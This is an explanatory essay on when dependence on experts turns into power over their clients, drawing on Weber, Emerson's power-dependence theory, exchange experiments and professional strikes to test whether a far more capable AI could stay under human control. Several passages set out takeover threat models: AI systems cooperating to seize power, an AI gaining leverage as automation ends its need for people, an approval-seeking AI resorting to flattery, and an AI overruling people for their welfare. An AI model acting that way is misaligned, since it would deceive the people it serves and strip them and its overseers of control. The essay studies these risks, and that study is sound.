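# When dependence on experts does not transfer power to them, and whether the same would hold for a far more capable AI

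## The argument from doctors, pilots and engineers

Patients depend on doctors, passengers on pilots, and drivers on the engineers who design bridges. These experts know far more about their work than the people they serve, most of whom could not check it, yet they do not govern anybody. Some people conclude that humans could likewise depend on artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable than themselves and still be in charge. Others disagree because whatever stops a surgeon from ruling her patients might not stop an AI that outperforms every surgeon, lawyer and regulator.

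### Weber on slaves and officials

The question of when a servant's usefulness or knowledge turns into rule over the master is much older than AI. The German sociologist Max Weber seems to give two opposite answers a few lines apart in *Economy and Society* (English edition 1968). In one, he denies that state officials must be powerful simply because the state cannot do without them. If being indispensable gave people power, he argues, slaves ought to have ruled wherever an economy ran on slave labour and free people shunned work as degrading. He had already written to Robert Michels in November 1906 that slaves had been ten times, even a thousand times, as necessary as the workers of his own day, and that it had got them nothing.

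Weber wrote that the power of a fully developed bureaucracy is great, and normally overwhelming. He thought a political master dealing with trained officials is always "in the position of a dilettante facing the expert", whether the master is a king, a parliament or a whole people with the right to remove officials.

Both remarks can be true because slaves had labour that the master needed, while an official has knowledge that the master lacks. The master could see whether slaves had ploughed the field, and he could punish or sell any one of them and keep the rest. He often cannot tell whether an official has carried out an order or quietly dropped it. Weber's example is Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose angry decrees on the abolition of serfdom came to nothing because his officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas. Weber also observed that officials add to this advantage by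 keeping what they know secret, and that they prefer a poorly informed parliament. Being needed therefore gives a servant no power by itself, but it may give a great deal when the servant also has knowledge that the master cannot check.

Weber still thought the master had some control. A king could replace troublesome officials because others were always waiting for promotion, and rulers set up councils in which one expert kept another in check. A constitutional king often controlled his officials better than an absolute monarch did, because at least some criticism of them was public, while the absolute monarch knew only what his officials told him. In each case the master had another source of staff or information.

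### LeCun's version

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has argued for years that AI will be like a clever staff. Futurism quoted a post from his time as chief AI scientist at Meta, in which he wrote that "Political, business, and military leaders have staff and advisors who are often smarter" than they are, and asked why anyone should feel threatened by leading smarter machines. In another post, which The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reported, he granted that AI will at some point surpass humans in every domain humans can handle, but he still expected humans to set the agenda. He argued that the drive to dominate varies from person to person and has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence", so engineers can build an AI that resembles a brilliant staff member with no wish to dominate.

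LeCun's plainest dated statement is from Nvidia's GTC conference on 18 March 2025, where he said of our relationship with future AI, including superintelligence, that "we're going to be their boss" (Shibu, 2025, *'We're Going to Be Their Boss'*). He has since left Meta and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, but he has kept the view. In February 2026 he described AI as a set of smarter assistants that humans will manage, and advised people to attract colleagues smarter than themselves (Panda, 2026, *India AI Impact Summit 2026*). On 1 October 2026 he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to the headline of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

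The argument contains two claims that need different support. One is the observation that leaders whose staff are cleverer than they are still make the decisions. This is true, but it mostly concerns who has the right to decide, and Frederick had that right too.

The other claim is about motive. LeCun is surely correct that intelligence and a taste for dominating people are different traits. But Weber's officials could shelve the decrees without wanting to dominate anyone or take the throne; a low opinion of the king's idea was enough. The philosopher Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes the corresponding worry about AI: money and similar resources help with almost any goal, so a system that pursues a goal may gather them without any drive for rank. Bales himself guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. LeCun would have to reply that engineers can give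 an AI goals that never conflict with those of its boss. That is a claim about training methods, and the behaviour of human staff is not evidence for it.

### How much power does intelligence bring?

LeCun doubts that a smarter machine would want to rule, and Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has doubted how much its intelligence would help it do so. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), she argues that humans owe their power mainly to each other. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day for a pot of water, while a person of average intelligence in modern America can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists alive, worked on it.

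She adds that the smarter party often fails to take control. Elephants, for example, do not rule gnats. People with an IQ of 130 earn, by the rough estimate she gives, $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, an advantage that falls far short of domination. Power also comes from money, social standing, allies and a reputation for honesty, and an AI may have little of these, particularly if its wages go to its owner.

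These are good reasons not to assume that a smarter AI would be in control, but they are less reassuring when people depend on it heavily. Much of Grace's case rests on the possibility that humans refuse to give an AI property, positions or a hearing. People who come to depend on an AI will already have given it many of these things, just as a hospital gives a surgeon an operating theatre and a staff. Her essay also concerns systems "somewhat more capable than the most capable human", and she treats the total amount of AI labour as decisive. She thinks systems that together slightly exceeded von Neumann probably could not take over the world, whereas systems equal to a million present-day civilisations probably could. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she sees no grounds for thinking it overwhelmingly likely.

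### A patient and a surgeon

Grace also complains that "control" and "power" are vague words in this debate. An example can make them more exact. A patient has a failing heart valve, and a surgeon can replace it.

One party depends on another to the extent that it wants something from the other and would find it hard to get elsewhere. A patient who badly wants an operation depends only a little on his surgeon if four others in the city perform it, but a great deal if she is the only one he can reach.

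Power is the resistance one party could overcome in another. Suppose the surgeon wants the patient to join a drug trial and he would rather not. If she could get him to join anyway, she has power over him, and the stronger the objection she could override, the more power she has. Power in this sense is a relation between two parties, not a trait of one. The surgeon has none over a healthy stranger, and the patient has some over her if she needs his fee. The sociologist Richard Emerson built a theory of power on this two-way need. Power also exists when nobody uses it, and Bales likewise counts the mere ability to control someone as power.

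Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision. The patient has it here, because the surgeon may not operate until he agrees. De facto authority belongs to the person whose judgement settles the decision, with or without that right. If the patient would agree to whatever the surgeon recommends, the surgeon has de facto authority over the operation, though the patient still has formal authority.

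A surgeon can have de facto authority over a patient without having power over him, because a patient who trusts her puts up no resistance for her to overcome. Nor does such authority always disempower the people who accept it. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good, and it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. To rule the patient, the surgeon would have to be able to override his objections in matters well beyond his operation, and he would have to be unable to take back the decisions he had left to her. Ordinary surgeons are nowhere near that position, and this is what people mean when they say that experts do not rule.

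### "What makes you boss?"

One reply is that the surgeon's skill never gave her a right to command. In *Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2007) calls the step from knowing best to being in charge the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. The surgeon is allowed to operate mainly because the patient consented. Her skill gives him a good reason to consent, but it does not replace his consent.

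In an earlier exchange, Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund argued that the step from expertise to rule is missing a premise, such as "whoever knows best may make the laws and enforce them". With that principle, he notes, we could find out whether Catholics had a right to rule everyone else just by finding out whether Catholicism was true. He thinks a claim to expertise can justify political authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept it, including people who are mistaken.

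Estlund's opponent in that exchange, the economist Bryan Caplan, replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", when true, is a better answer than "because there are more of us". In *The distribution of authority*, Quong (2010) disputes Estlund's reasoning more than his preference for democracy. He denies that rule by experts involves extra authority, compared with democracy, that would need extra justification. He argues that Estlund assumes, without saying so, that egalitarian distributions of authority need less justification than others, and he defends that assumption using John Rawls's ideas.

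That dispute is about rightful authority. Estlund defines authority as a moral power to require or forbid actions by command, and he sets aside "brute power", which he compares to a knife that people can use rightly or wrongly. If he is right, an AI that knew best on every question would still have no right to command anyone. How much human resistance it could overcome is a separate, factual question. LeCun's complaint sounds similar, but he objects to the prediction that the smarter party will dominate, while Estlund objects to the claim that the wiser party should.

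A recognised right has practical force because other people will back it. A nurse will not prepare a patient who has refused the operation, and a court will punish a surgeon who goes ahead. The patient's formal authority therefore protects him as long as such people can notice a breach and act on it.

### The argument, step by step

With these terms in place, the strongest form of the argument runs as follows.

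1. People depend heavily on experts whose work they cannot judge for themselves, and they often leave those experts de facto authority over it.
2. Experts have not gained the power to rule the people they serve.
3. A set of safeguards prevents it, and these do not require the client to be as able as the expert.
4. People could place the same safeguards, or equally good ones, around an AI more capable than any human.
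5. So dependence on such an AI need not make it the ruler of the people who depend on it.

The conclusion is modest, which is a strength. It does not predict that AI will be obedient. It says only that dependence on a superior does not lead to subjection by necessity, and the human cases do establish that much. Most of the doubt falls on whether the safeguards would carry over from human experts to the AI. There are seven of them:

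- The surgeon needs patients, as they need her.
- The patient can tell whether he feels better, and the hospital can count how many of her patients die.
- Another surgeon can give a second opinion or take over the case.
- Her fees, her contract and the threat of a lawsuit make it costly for her to harm him.
- A licensing body decides who may practise and can end her career.
- Her training and the opinion of her colleagues have given her standards that she keeps when nobody is watching.
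- Her advice is still advice, which the patient can decline and which carries little weight outside medicine.

The patient does not have to match the surgeon's ability for any of these safeguards to work, but somebody usually does. The second opinion comes from another surgeon, and a court or licensing body deciding whether she was negligent asks other surgeons. Several of the seven safeguards include a peer check, meaning a check that only other experts of similar ability can carry out.

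### The test case

A surgeon is far better than her patient at surgery, but she has equals in the colleagues who review her work and the lawyer who sues her. The argument is hardest to apply to an AI that serves people but has no such equals, because it outperforms every human in nearly every field, including the work of checking it. "Far more capable AI" here means a system of that kind. It goes well beyond what Grace calls superhuman, so a safeguard that fails against it may still hold against a system only a little better than the best humans. But LeCun cannot dismiss this case as fantasy, since he expects AI to pass humans in every domain eventually.

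The number of such systems matters. Bales distinguishes a single system that is more capable than humans across many domains from several systems, each superior in different domains, that cooperate to seize power. He suggests that whether several would cooperate depends on whether they can reason in the way cooperation requires, whether humans have anything to offer in an alliance, and whether the systems have better ways of cooperating with one another than with humans. A patient can play one surgeon off against another because the second has no particular reason to cover for the first. People might be able to do the same with rival AI systems. But if the systems cooperated, or were copies of a single model, a person would in effect have only one adviser.

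No system known by mid-October 2026 fits the description, and researchers disagree about how close the present ones are. LeCun told an audience in Paris on 16 September that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). In Seoul on 12 October he said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software development, it mostly reproduces what people already know (Park Ji-eun, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, 2026, in Korean). The software exception is important here because much of the work of checking an AI system is software work. The machine-learning researcher Michael I. Jordan goes further than LeCun, calling "superintelligence" a science-fiction term in an interview of 4 October (Cerf, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*,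 2026).

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who head two leading AI companies, take the opposite view. Park notes that both have raised the fear that people could lose control of AI, and Amodei has called for slower development of the most advanced models. LeCun's forecast is at least partly about timing. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), he said in June 2026 that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center next year", but he also hoped that his company's different approach would lead to systems that can plan and reason, "perhaps all the way to human intelligence".

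## Mutual need and the balance of power

A surgeon needs patients just as they need her, and this is the most obvious reason she does not rule them. But the two needs are seldom equally strong, and Richard Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) examines what follows when they differ. His "actors" may be persons or groups, so the theory covers a state and its citizens as well as a surgeon and her patient.

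### Two equations

Emerson's theory starts from dependence, which varies with how strongly someone wants something and how hard it is to get elsewhere. That difficulty includes what they would have to give up to use the alternatives. Emerson leaves how these two factors combine as an empirical question.

He then sets the power of each side equal to the dependence of the other:

Pab = Dba

Pba = Dab

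Pab is A's power over B, and Dba is B's dependence on A. A's power advantage is Pab minus Pba, which is negative when B has more power.

We should expect one person's power over another to equal the other's dependence on them. Suppose a doctor presses a patient to join a drug trial. He will give in as long as joining would be less bad for him than losing her as his doctor. His dependence on her is how much he would lose without her, so it is also the strongest objection she could override.

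A simple rule, which is not Emerson's, measures dependence as the value of a service minus the value of the best alternative. Suppose treatment by his own doctor is worth 100 to the patient and treatment by the next doctor is worth 95. He needs treatment badly, but his dependence on his own doctor is only 5. If he would lose 10 by joining the trial, he will change doctors rather than join. Now suppose all the city's doctors act as a cartel, and the best he can get without them is a pharmacist's advice, worth 20. His dependence rises to 80. His doctor can now get him into the trial, even though he is no sicker and she is no more skilled.

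The doctor also depends on the patient. Suppose treating him is worth 30 to her, after allowing for her time and effort, and treating the next person in the waiting room is worth 28. Her dependence on him is the difference, 2. Her power advantage is therefore 3 when the doctors compete and 78 when they act together.

These numbers also help explain why Weber's slaves gained nothing from being indispensable as a group, since a master could easily do without any one of them. Only a joint refusal to work would have made masters feel their need, and masters could punish refusal with starvation or death. Being needed gives people power when they are hard to replace and can bear the consequences of refusing. Doctors and pilots who strike together may meet both conditions.

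### Why balance does not remove power

When two actors depend on each other equally, neither has an advantage, but Emerson argues that each still has power over the other. He compares two casual friends with Nathan Leopold and Richard Loeb, who murdered a boy together in 1924. Both relations may be balanced, yet Leopold and Loeb could push each other much further than the friends could. A pair with dependences of 5 and 5 has the same power advantage, zero, as a pair with 80 and 80. Emerson measures a relation's cohesion, or how strongly it holds together, by averaging the two dependences.

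*Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009), a review of how scholars extended Emerson's idea to organisations, gives the example of General Motors and Fisher Body. General Motors could not easily buy car bodies in volume from anyone else, and Fisher had no other customer of that size, so each firm had power over the other.

Strong mutual need may also make people less willing to leave. Lawler and Yoon, in *Commitment in exchange relations*, predict that partners will become attached and stay together despite attractive alternatives when their power is more equal and their total power over each other is greater. This can be good between friends, but someone who relies on a servant may stop looking for the alternatives that would keep his dependence low.

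Emerson's equations also do not confine power to one field. In his example, one person depends on another for love and respect, and the other draws them into crime. Similarly, if a patient depended heavily enough on a doctor, the doctor could make demands unrelated to medicine.

Emerson thinks other people limit what a powerful person can demand. A dean can make a professor hand in his grades on time because the rest of the faculty backs the demand. If the dean told him to polish the dean's car, the faculty would take the professor's side. Emerson uses "authority" for power that a group supports and limits in this way. A surgeon who tells her patient to fast before an operation has the hospital's support, but she would lose it if she told him how to vote. The hospital and her colleagues can limit her in this way only because she depends on them.

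### Four ways back to balance

Emerson expects lopsided relations to be unstable because the stronger side tends to use its advantage, which pushes the weaker side to change something. Each side's dependence on the other has two variables, so exactly four changes can move a relation back towards balance. Emerson illustrates them mainly with children at play, but all four are possible in the city where the doctors act as one.

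The patient can become less dependent on the doctors by wanting the treatment less. Someone with a bad knee may decide to live with it, which leaves him with less to fear from the doctors but means giving up hiking. If he comes to care half as much about being well, treatment is worth 50 to him and the pharmacist's advice 10, so his dependence falls from 80 to 40.

He can find another source. A hospital abroad that is worth 85 to him after travel costs cuts his dependence to 15. A company whose systems only one engineer understands does the same by training a second. Davis and Cobb note that manufacturers routinely keep more than one supplier for this reason.

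Patients can also join together, which takes away the doctors' alternatives. Emerson's example is organised labour. An insurance fund or a national health service can bargain for every patient at once, so a doctor who refuses its terms loses all her patients. If other work is worth only 5 to her for each patient lost, her dependence rises from 2 to 25.

Finally, the patients can make the doctors value the relation more, usually by giving them status. Emerson observes that a group's most valued members are the most likely to leave, because other groups want them too. Prestige helps to keep them, since many people prize it, and the group gives up little by granting it. A hospital that makes its best surgeon a professor gives her something she would lose by leaving. If honours from the patients' fund raise the value to a doctor of treating its members from 30 to 50, the doctor's dependence on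 the fund rises from 25 to 45 for each patient.

| Situation | Patient's dependence | Doctor's dependence | Doctor's power advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors compete | 100 − 95 = 5 | 30 − 28 = 2 | 3 |
| Doctors act as one | 100 − 20 = 80 | 30 − 28 = 2 | 78 |
| Doctors act as one; patient cares half as much | 50 − 10 = 40 | 30 − 28 = 2 | 38 |
| Doctors act as one; patient can go abroad | 100 − 85 = 15 | 30 − 28 = 2 | 13 |
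| Doctors act as one; patients bargain together | 100 − 20 = 80 | 30 − 5 = 25 | 55 |
| Doctors act as one; patients bargain together and honour them | 100 − 20 = 80 | 50 − 5 = 45 | 35 |

The last column assumes that a single scale can measure what both sides want. Emerson doesn't provide one, and leaves researchers to define their own measures in each study.

### When complying stops hurting

The weaker side sometimes changes its values instead, so that meeting the stronger side's demands is less painful. Emerson calls this cost reduction and distinguishes it from the four balancing operations. His dated example is a young woman with a strict upbringing who badly wants to go out with a man who is also seeing others. When he makes sexual advances, she may revise her moral views until the demand no longer troubles her, or she may lose interest in dating and turn to a career. Turning to a career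 reduces his power over her, while revising her moral views leaves his power intact and her vulnerable to further demands.

A patient might go through the same change. He dislikes the idea of the drug trial but cannot risk losing his doctor. After a few weeks he has persuaded himself that taking part is a public duty, and he joins gladly. His dependence is still 80, so the table does not cover his case.

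Cost reduction makes power hard to see. Emerson notes that power is visible only when one side makes a demand that the other would rather refuse. Once the patient has persuaded himself that he is happy to comply, an observer sees a willing volunteer and a considerate doctor. Emerson describes a change that the weaker side makes in itself, but an adviser could also deliberately try to produce it.

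Despite this difficulty, the argument from experts holds fairly well for human experts, because patients do refuse operations and change doctors. If people relied on an AI for most things, a lack of conflict would be much weaker evidence that they were still in charge, because they might have learned to want what the AI proposed.

### What the experiments found

Emerson and the sociologist Karen Cook began to test the theory in the laboratory in the 1970s. *Social Exchange Networks*, by Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, reviews their experiments and many later ones. In the experiment that Cook and Emerson published in 1978, every participant had the same number of trading partners. Every link was equally valuable in the balanced network, but in the unbalanced one a trade with the person at the centre was worth more than a trade between two people at the edge. The gap in earnings between centre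 and edge became very small in the balanced network and persisted in the unbalanced one.

Cook and Emerson report that participants in strong positions behaved as powerful people would, even though they did not know which position they held or how much power it gave them. This bears on LeCun's point about motive, because participants did not need a drive to dominate. Those who simply bargained for themselves did better when their partners had worse alternatives. But Cook and Emerson also found that a sense of fairness and personal commitments between partners restrained those in strong positions. An AI might lack these restraints unless its makers managed to build them in.

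In 1983 Cook, Emerson and two colleagues introduced a design that many later bargaining experiments copied. The experimenters assign participants at random to fixed positions in a network, which had five people in the original version. Linked pairs exchange offers on how to divide a fixed sum, and a pair that does not agree in time gets nothing. Each person can close only one deal per round, so one pair's agreement may leave a third person with nobody to trade with. The 1983 team restricted what participants knew, to reduce the effect of a wish for equal shares. In an experiment by Cook and Toshio Yamagishi (1993), people in strong positions earned more than people in weak ones, as the theory predicts.

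In another experiment, Cook and Gillmore (1984) put one strong and two weak participants in a network and allowed coalitions. The weak participants combined against the strong one, more often when the power imbalance was greater. When they did, the coalition and the strong participant split the profits almost equally.

Power-dependence theory has serious rivals. Barry Markovsky, David Willer and others developed one of them, Network Exchange Theory, in the 1980s as a critique of it, and later made the risk of being shut out of trading altogether central to their theory. In 2008 Willer and a colleague compared ten theories of this kind, and a formal version of power-dependence theory, by Cook and Yamagishi, came ninth. Willer had helped develop the model that came first, so the ranking calls for some caution, but it is still a good reason not to treat numbers like those in the table as predictions.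 The two theories calculate power differently, but both trace much of it to a person's position among possible partners.

The experiments are also limited in what they can show about doctors and patients, because most of this early work dealt with binding bargains. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* compared such bargains with exchanges in which people do each other favours without agreeing on a return. It predicted that people would use power less when trading favours, and the results partly supported this. A family doctor and a patient of twenty years may be closer to trading favours than to striking a deal.

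The evidence on firms has a different weakness. According to Davis and Cobb, early studies often compared whole industries and then drew conclusions about single companies. One study reported how often competitors shared directors, a practice American law had forbidden since 1914. The apparent competitors were probably just firms in the same very broad industry category, such as chemicals, which included both the drug maker Merck and the cosmetics firm Avon.

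### What an AI would need from people

To apply the theory to a far more capable AI, one has to ask what it would want that people could withhold.

An AI needs electricity and chips whatever its goal. At present people run the power stations, make the chips and replace broken servers, and these people could stop. Automating their work would end the AI's dependence on them. This might take some time even with a very capable AI, because an AI that outperforms humans in nearly every field could still be worse at skilled manual work.

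The subtraction rule shows how automation could reverse the balance of power. Suppose the AI's services are worth 100 to people, who could provide 20 of that for themselves. The human labour that keeps the AI running is also worth 100 to it, and it has no substitute. People depend on the AI by 80 and it depends on them by 100, so they have a power advantage of 20. If robots then take over nine-tenths of that labour, the AI's dependence on people drops to 10 and it gains an advantage of 70, even though it has become no more useful to anyone and has not tried to seize anything. If people have meanwhile forgotten how to do some of what the AI does for them, and can provide only 5 for themselves instead of 20, the AI's advantage is 85.

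Permission is different, because no machine can give human consent. An AI that the law does not allow to own property or sign contracts also needs a person or a company to do so for it, and this need could outlast every human job. But the AI would need only somebody's cooperation. If one company or country refused, it could turn to another, just as a doctor with many patients does not depend on any one of them. To have much power through permission, people would have to refuse together, and the AI could offer a great deal to anyone willing to cooperate.

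Requiring permission also works only while someone can enforce a refusal. Today bank staff, police officers and technicians can do that. If AI systems did those jobs too, a human refusal would stop an AI only if it chose to comply or other AI systems were willing to stop it.

Engineers might try to create a need that automation cannot end by building an AI that wants people's approval. In Emerson's terms, this resembles giving status, since it makes the stronger side want something only the weaker side can give. The AI would have to want approval itself, because an AI that cared only about human welfare might overrule people for the sake of their welfare, as a doctor who cares only about her patient's health may overrule him. But an AI that wanted approval might get it by flattery, and training might not instil the intended wish in the first place.

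People could always want the AI's services less. This is withdrawal, the only one of Emerson's four operations that requires nothing from the stronger side or anyone else. But the more people hand over to the AI, the more they lose by withdrawing, and the loss becomes very large once food, medicine and power supplies run on AI.

### When institutions need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies, and its scenario does not require an AI that seeks power. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and because these institutions could not run without human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need for people has mattered more than deliberate steering, and that it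 is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that could run without them.

Drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that states' need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers pushed governments to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse orders. People have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of American national output for over a century. If AI did most of the work, companies would have less reason to hire people and, as wages fell, less reason to make what people want.

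Their nearest real-world comparison is the rentier state, a government that lives largely on income such as oil revenue. It has less need to tax its citizens and can use its wealth to keep the loyalty of elites and the army, so it depends less on everyone else. AI could put many governments in this position by bringing in revenue, and it could also replace the police officers and soldiers who might refuse an order.

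Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy of taxing the profits of AI and sharing them out would move the problem to the state. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to listen to them. If it lived on taxes from AI and provided its citizens' income, it would have less reason to listen and more leverage over them. In Emerson's terms, the state would depend less on its citizens and they would depend more on it, and both changes would increase its power advantage.

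Even an AI that obeyed perfectly might give more power to the officials or company owners who controlled it. The argument from experts concludes only that the AI need not become the ruler, which could be true even if most people lost power to the few who gave the AI its instructions.

Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that institutions keep one another in check, as when states regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments. They answer that institutions can just as easily influence one another harmfully, and point to the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes. The example only partly supports them, because many governments did eventually restrict smoking. They could add that the officials and doctors who opposed the industry did not depend on it for their living.

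A stronger reply is that need cannot be the whole explanation. States pay for the care of severely disabled people who will never work or fight. Norway became rich from oil after 1969 and remained a democracy with a generous welfare system, so institutions that already answer to citizens can apparently survive a large fall in the state's need for citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues could respond that Norway still needed its citizens to staff its ministries, courts and army, and so lost only one of several reasons to serve them. No state has yet lost them all, so the historical record cannot settle the matter.

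Norway suggests that timing matters, since its citizens had secured their rights before the oil money arrived. People today still have leverage because they are needed, and they could use it to secure rights and controls that would outlast the need. Kulveit and colleagues propose watching for when that leverage starts to weaken. They would track the share of national output that goes to AI, separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also want limits on how much influence AI systems can accumulate, although they emphasise that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

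## When indispensable experts refuse to work

If dependence gives experts power, that power should be easiest to see when they stop working. When a whole profession strikes and states its demands, the public learns how long it can manage without those experts and what it will concede to get them back.

### Veblen's engineers

In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), the American economist Thorstein Veblen described modern industry as a set of processes so closely linked that trouble in one disturbs the others. He thought only engineers understood it well enough to keep it running. The owners distrusted their engineers but could not do without them, much like Weber's rulers and their officials. Yet the owners could still "hire and fire", and they held output down to keep prices up. Veblen suggested that a strike by engineers would quickly bring this system down, even though they were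 far fewer than one per cent of the population.

The last chapter of *The Engineers and the Price System* is more cautious. Veblen still believed that engineers could cripple industry within a few weeks. But they would then have to run it, which would require the support of railway workers, miners and factory workers, and a public willing to accept the change. Without this support they would be "substantially helpless" and would cause only a short period of hardship.

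The engineers did not have the support of the public or the workers. Veblen wrote that ordinary Americans admired businessmen and thought of engineers as cranks, while the workers belonged to rival unions that cared mainly about wages. Most engineers did not want to rebel either. They worked separately, under orders, and were fairly content. Anyone can help to stop a factory by staying at home, but running one takes the cooperation of many other people, who can also refuse to work.

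Some engineers did organise in those years. Layton's *Frederick Haynes Newell and the Revolt of the Engineers* describes how Newell, a former head of the federal irrigation service, tried to unite the profession so that engineers could plan American society. His American Association of Engineers grew from 2,300 members in January 1919 to 20,000 in September 1920, then shrank to about 5,000 within a few years. Reformers quarrelled with Newell, and the older engineering societies, dominated by engineers who had become executives, set up a rival body. Many younger members had joined because they were badly off, and they left when their finances improved. There had also been more engineers than jobs, so although industry could not run without engineers, a company could hire young ones cheaply and easily replace those it had.

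### The controllers of 1981

Air traffic controllers looked much harder to replace. On 3 August 1981, about 11,400 of the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 17,272 controllers walked out, according to *Air Traffic Control System*, an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Their union, PATCO, had asked for a 32-hour week and a separate federal pay scale (*PATCO Strike*), and its members had rejected a deal that would have raised pay by up to 11 per cent. US airlines ran 14,000 flights a day, and according to *More Than a Labor Dispute* the strikers expected the strike to ground the planes.

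They had some reason to expect it. In 1970 just over 2,000 controllers called in sick and nearly halted commercial flying, according to ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981*. But that history had also led the government and the airlines to write detailed plans for a strike. The union then prepared openly for months, which gave the FAA time to act on those plans. AIN's *Control issues 25 years after PATCO strike* (2006) describes how the FAA moved hundreds of military controllers to where they would be most useful, closed many quiet towers and sent their staff to busier ones.

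When the strike began, about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had stayed at work and 900 military controllers ran the system. The safety board found that the system could still handle 75 to 83 per cent of the airlines' earlier schedule.

The law also favored the government, since federal employees had no right to strike. President Ronald Reagan, whom the union had backed in the 1980 election, gave the controllers 48 hours to return. He dismissed those who stayed out and, according to EBSCO's *Air Traffic Controllers Declare a Strike*, permanently barred them from being rehired. The FAA began taking on new recruits on 17 August. UTA Libraries' *The 1981 PATCO Strike* cites one writer's view that the public blamed the union for the disruption. A former striker, Ron Taylor, told AIN that nobody had thought the government would fire 12,000 professionals and put the system at risk. But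 the plan had made that risk much smaller than the union supposed.

### The Saskatchewan doctors of 1962

The government of the Canadian province of Saskatchewan had fewer substitutes to call on and no ban on strikes. On 1 July 1962 it introduced universal public insurance for doctors' bills, the first such scheme in North America, and most of the province's doctors stopped work. They wanted to keep the government from becoming the only buyer of medical care. But the governing party had campaigned on the plan in 1960 and won 38 of the 55 seats.

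The fullest account is Badgley and Wolfe's *Medical Care and Conflict in Saskatchewan*. Their account calls for some caution because they supported the plan and, according to the Saskatchewan Council for Archives and Archivists' *1962*, Samuel Wolfe had left his university post to help organise a clinic that treated patients during the strike. Badgley and Wolfe accept that doctors were free to stop practising, though a doctor who abandoned a patient during treatment could be liable for damages.

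Before the strike, the government had advertised in the British medical journal *The Lancet* and interviewed volunteers in London. British doctors were particularly useful because, in theory, they could practise in the province once they proved their qualifications, whereas the local profession could scrutinise Americans' training. Citizens' groups opened clinics and hired some of the newcomers. The established doctors tried to make the newcomers less useful by denying some of them hospital privileges and refusing to consult with them, and one president of a district medical society called them "scab labour". Meanwhile, the strikers staffed an emergency service in the hospitals, which protected patients but also made it easier for the government to hold out.

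Most newspapers in the province backed the doctors, while most editors elsewhere in Canada condemned the strike. A protest at the legislature on 11 July drew about 4,000 people, a tenth of the number the organisers had hoped for, according to The Encyclopedia of Saskatchewan. By mid-July some doctors were returning to work.

Lord Taylor, a British peer and physician, mediated a settlement on 23 July, after 23 days. The doctors accepted compulsory public insurance, which they had gone on strike to defeat. In return, they could practise outside the plan or bill it through their own insurance companies. The government paid 85 per cent of the doctors' own fee schedule, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Saskatchewan Doctors Strike*. The governing party lost the 1964 election, and Badgley and Wolfe think the alliance that formed around the doctors may have contributed. But the insurance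 plan survived and became the federal government's model for a national scheme.

### The South Korean trainees of 2024

In February 2024 the South Korean government announced that medical schools would admit 5,058 students in 2025, an increase of 2,000. Thousands of trainee doctors walked out. Times Higher Education's *South Korean doctors oppose expansion of medical school places* (2024) reported that they wanted the government to deal with low pay and poor working conditions first. By May more than 10,000 junior doctors had left, according to JURIST's *South Korea Supreme Court upholds government plan to increase medical school admissions* (2024).

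The government threatened to suspend the trainees' licences, the Supreme Court let the expansion go ahead, and early opinion polls showed that most people wanted more doctors. Senior doctors and nurses took over some of the trainees' work, and the government sent military doctors to help. But it had no reserve of trainees, and the usual supply of new ones stopped because medical students had also left their classes.

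The government gave way in steps. It cut the 2025 intake to 4,567, and in March 2025 it offered to return to 3,058 from 2026 if the trainees and students came back by the end of the month, according to Times Higher Education's *Korea offers to revoke medical school expansion to end strike* (2025). President Yoon Suk Yeol, who had pushed the expansion, lost office in April 2025 over his declaration of martial law. Later that month the government set the 2026 intake at 3,058. Reuters' *South Korea revives plan to add medical students; doctors criticise bid* (2026) dates the end of the crisis to late 2025, more than a year and a half after it began.

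In February 2026 the next government, under Lee Jae Myung, raised the number again, announcing an intake of 3,548 for 2027 and an increase of more than 3,340 places over five years. That averages about 670 a year, a third of Yoon's 2,000. The president of the Korean Medical Association left the policy meeting early to boycott the vote, Newsday (2026) reported, but the education ministry confirmed the figure in March. The extra places all go to students who agree to work for ten years in regions short of doctors. Shin, in *A surprising new path beyond Korea’s medical-school frenzy*, notes that this track drew about 11 applicants for every place despite the association's opposition. On 4 November the government chose two universities to open new medical schools in 2030, with 100 students a year between them, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't announces successful candidates to host two new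 regional medical schools* (2026).

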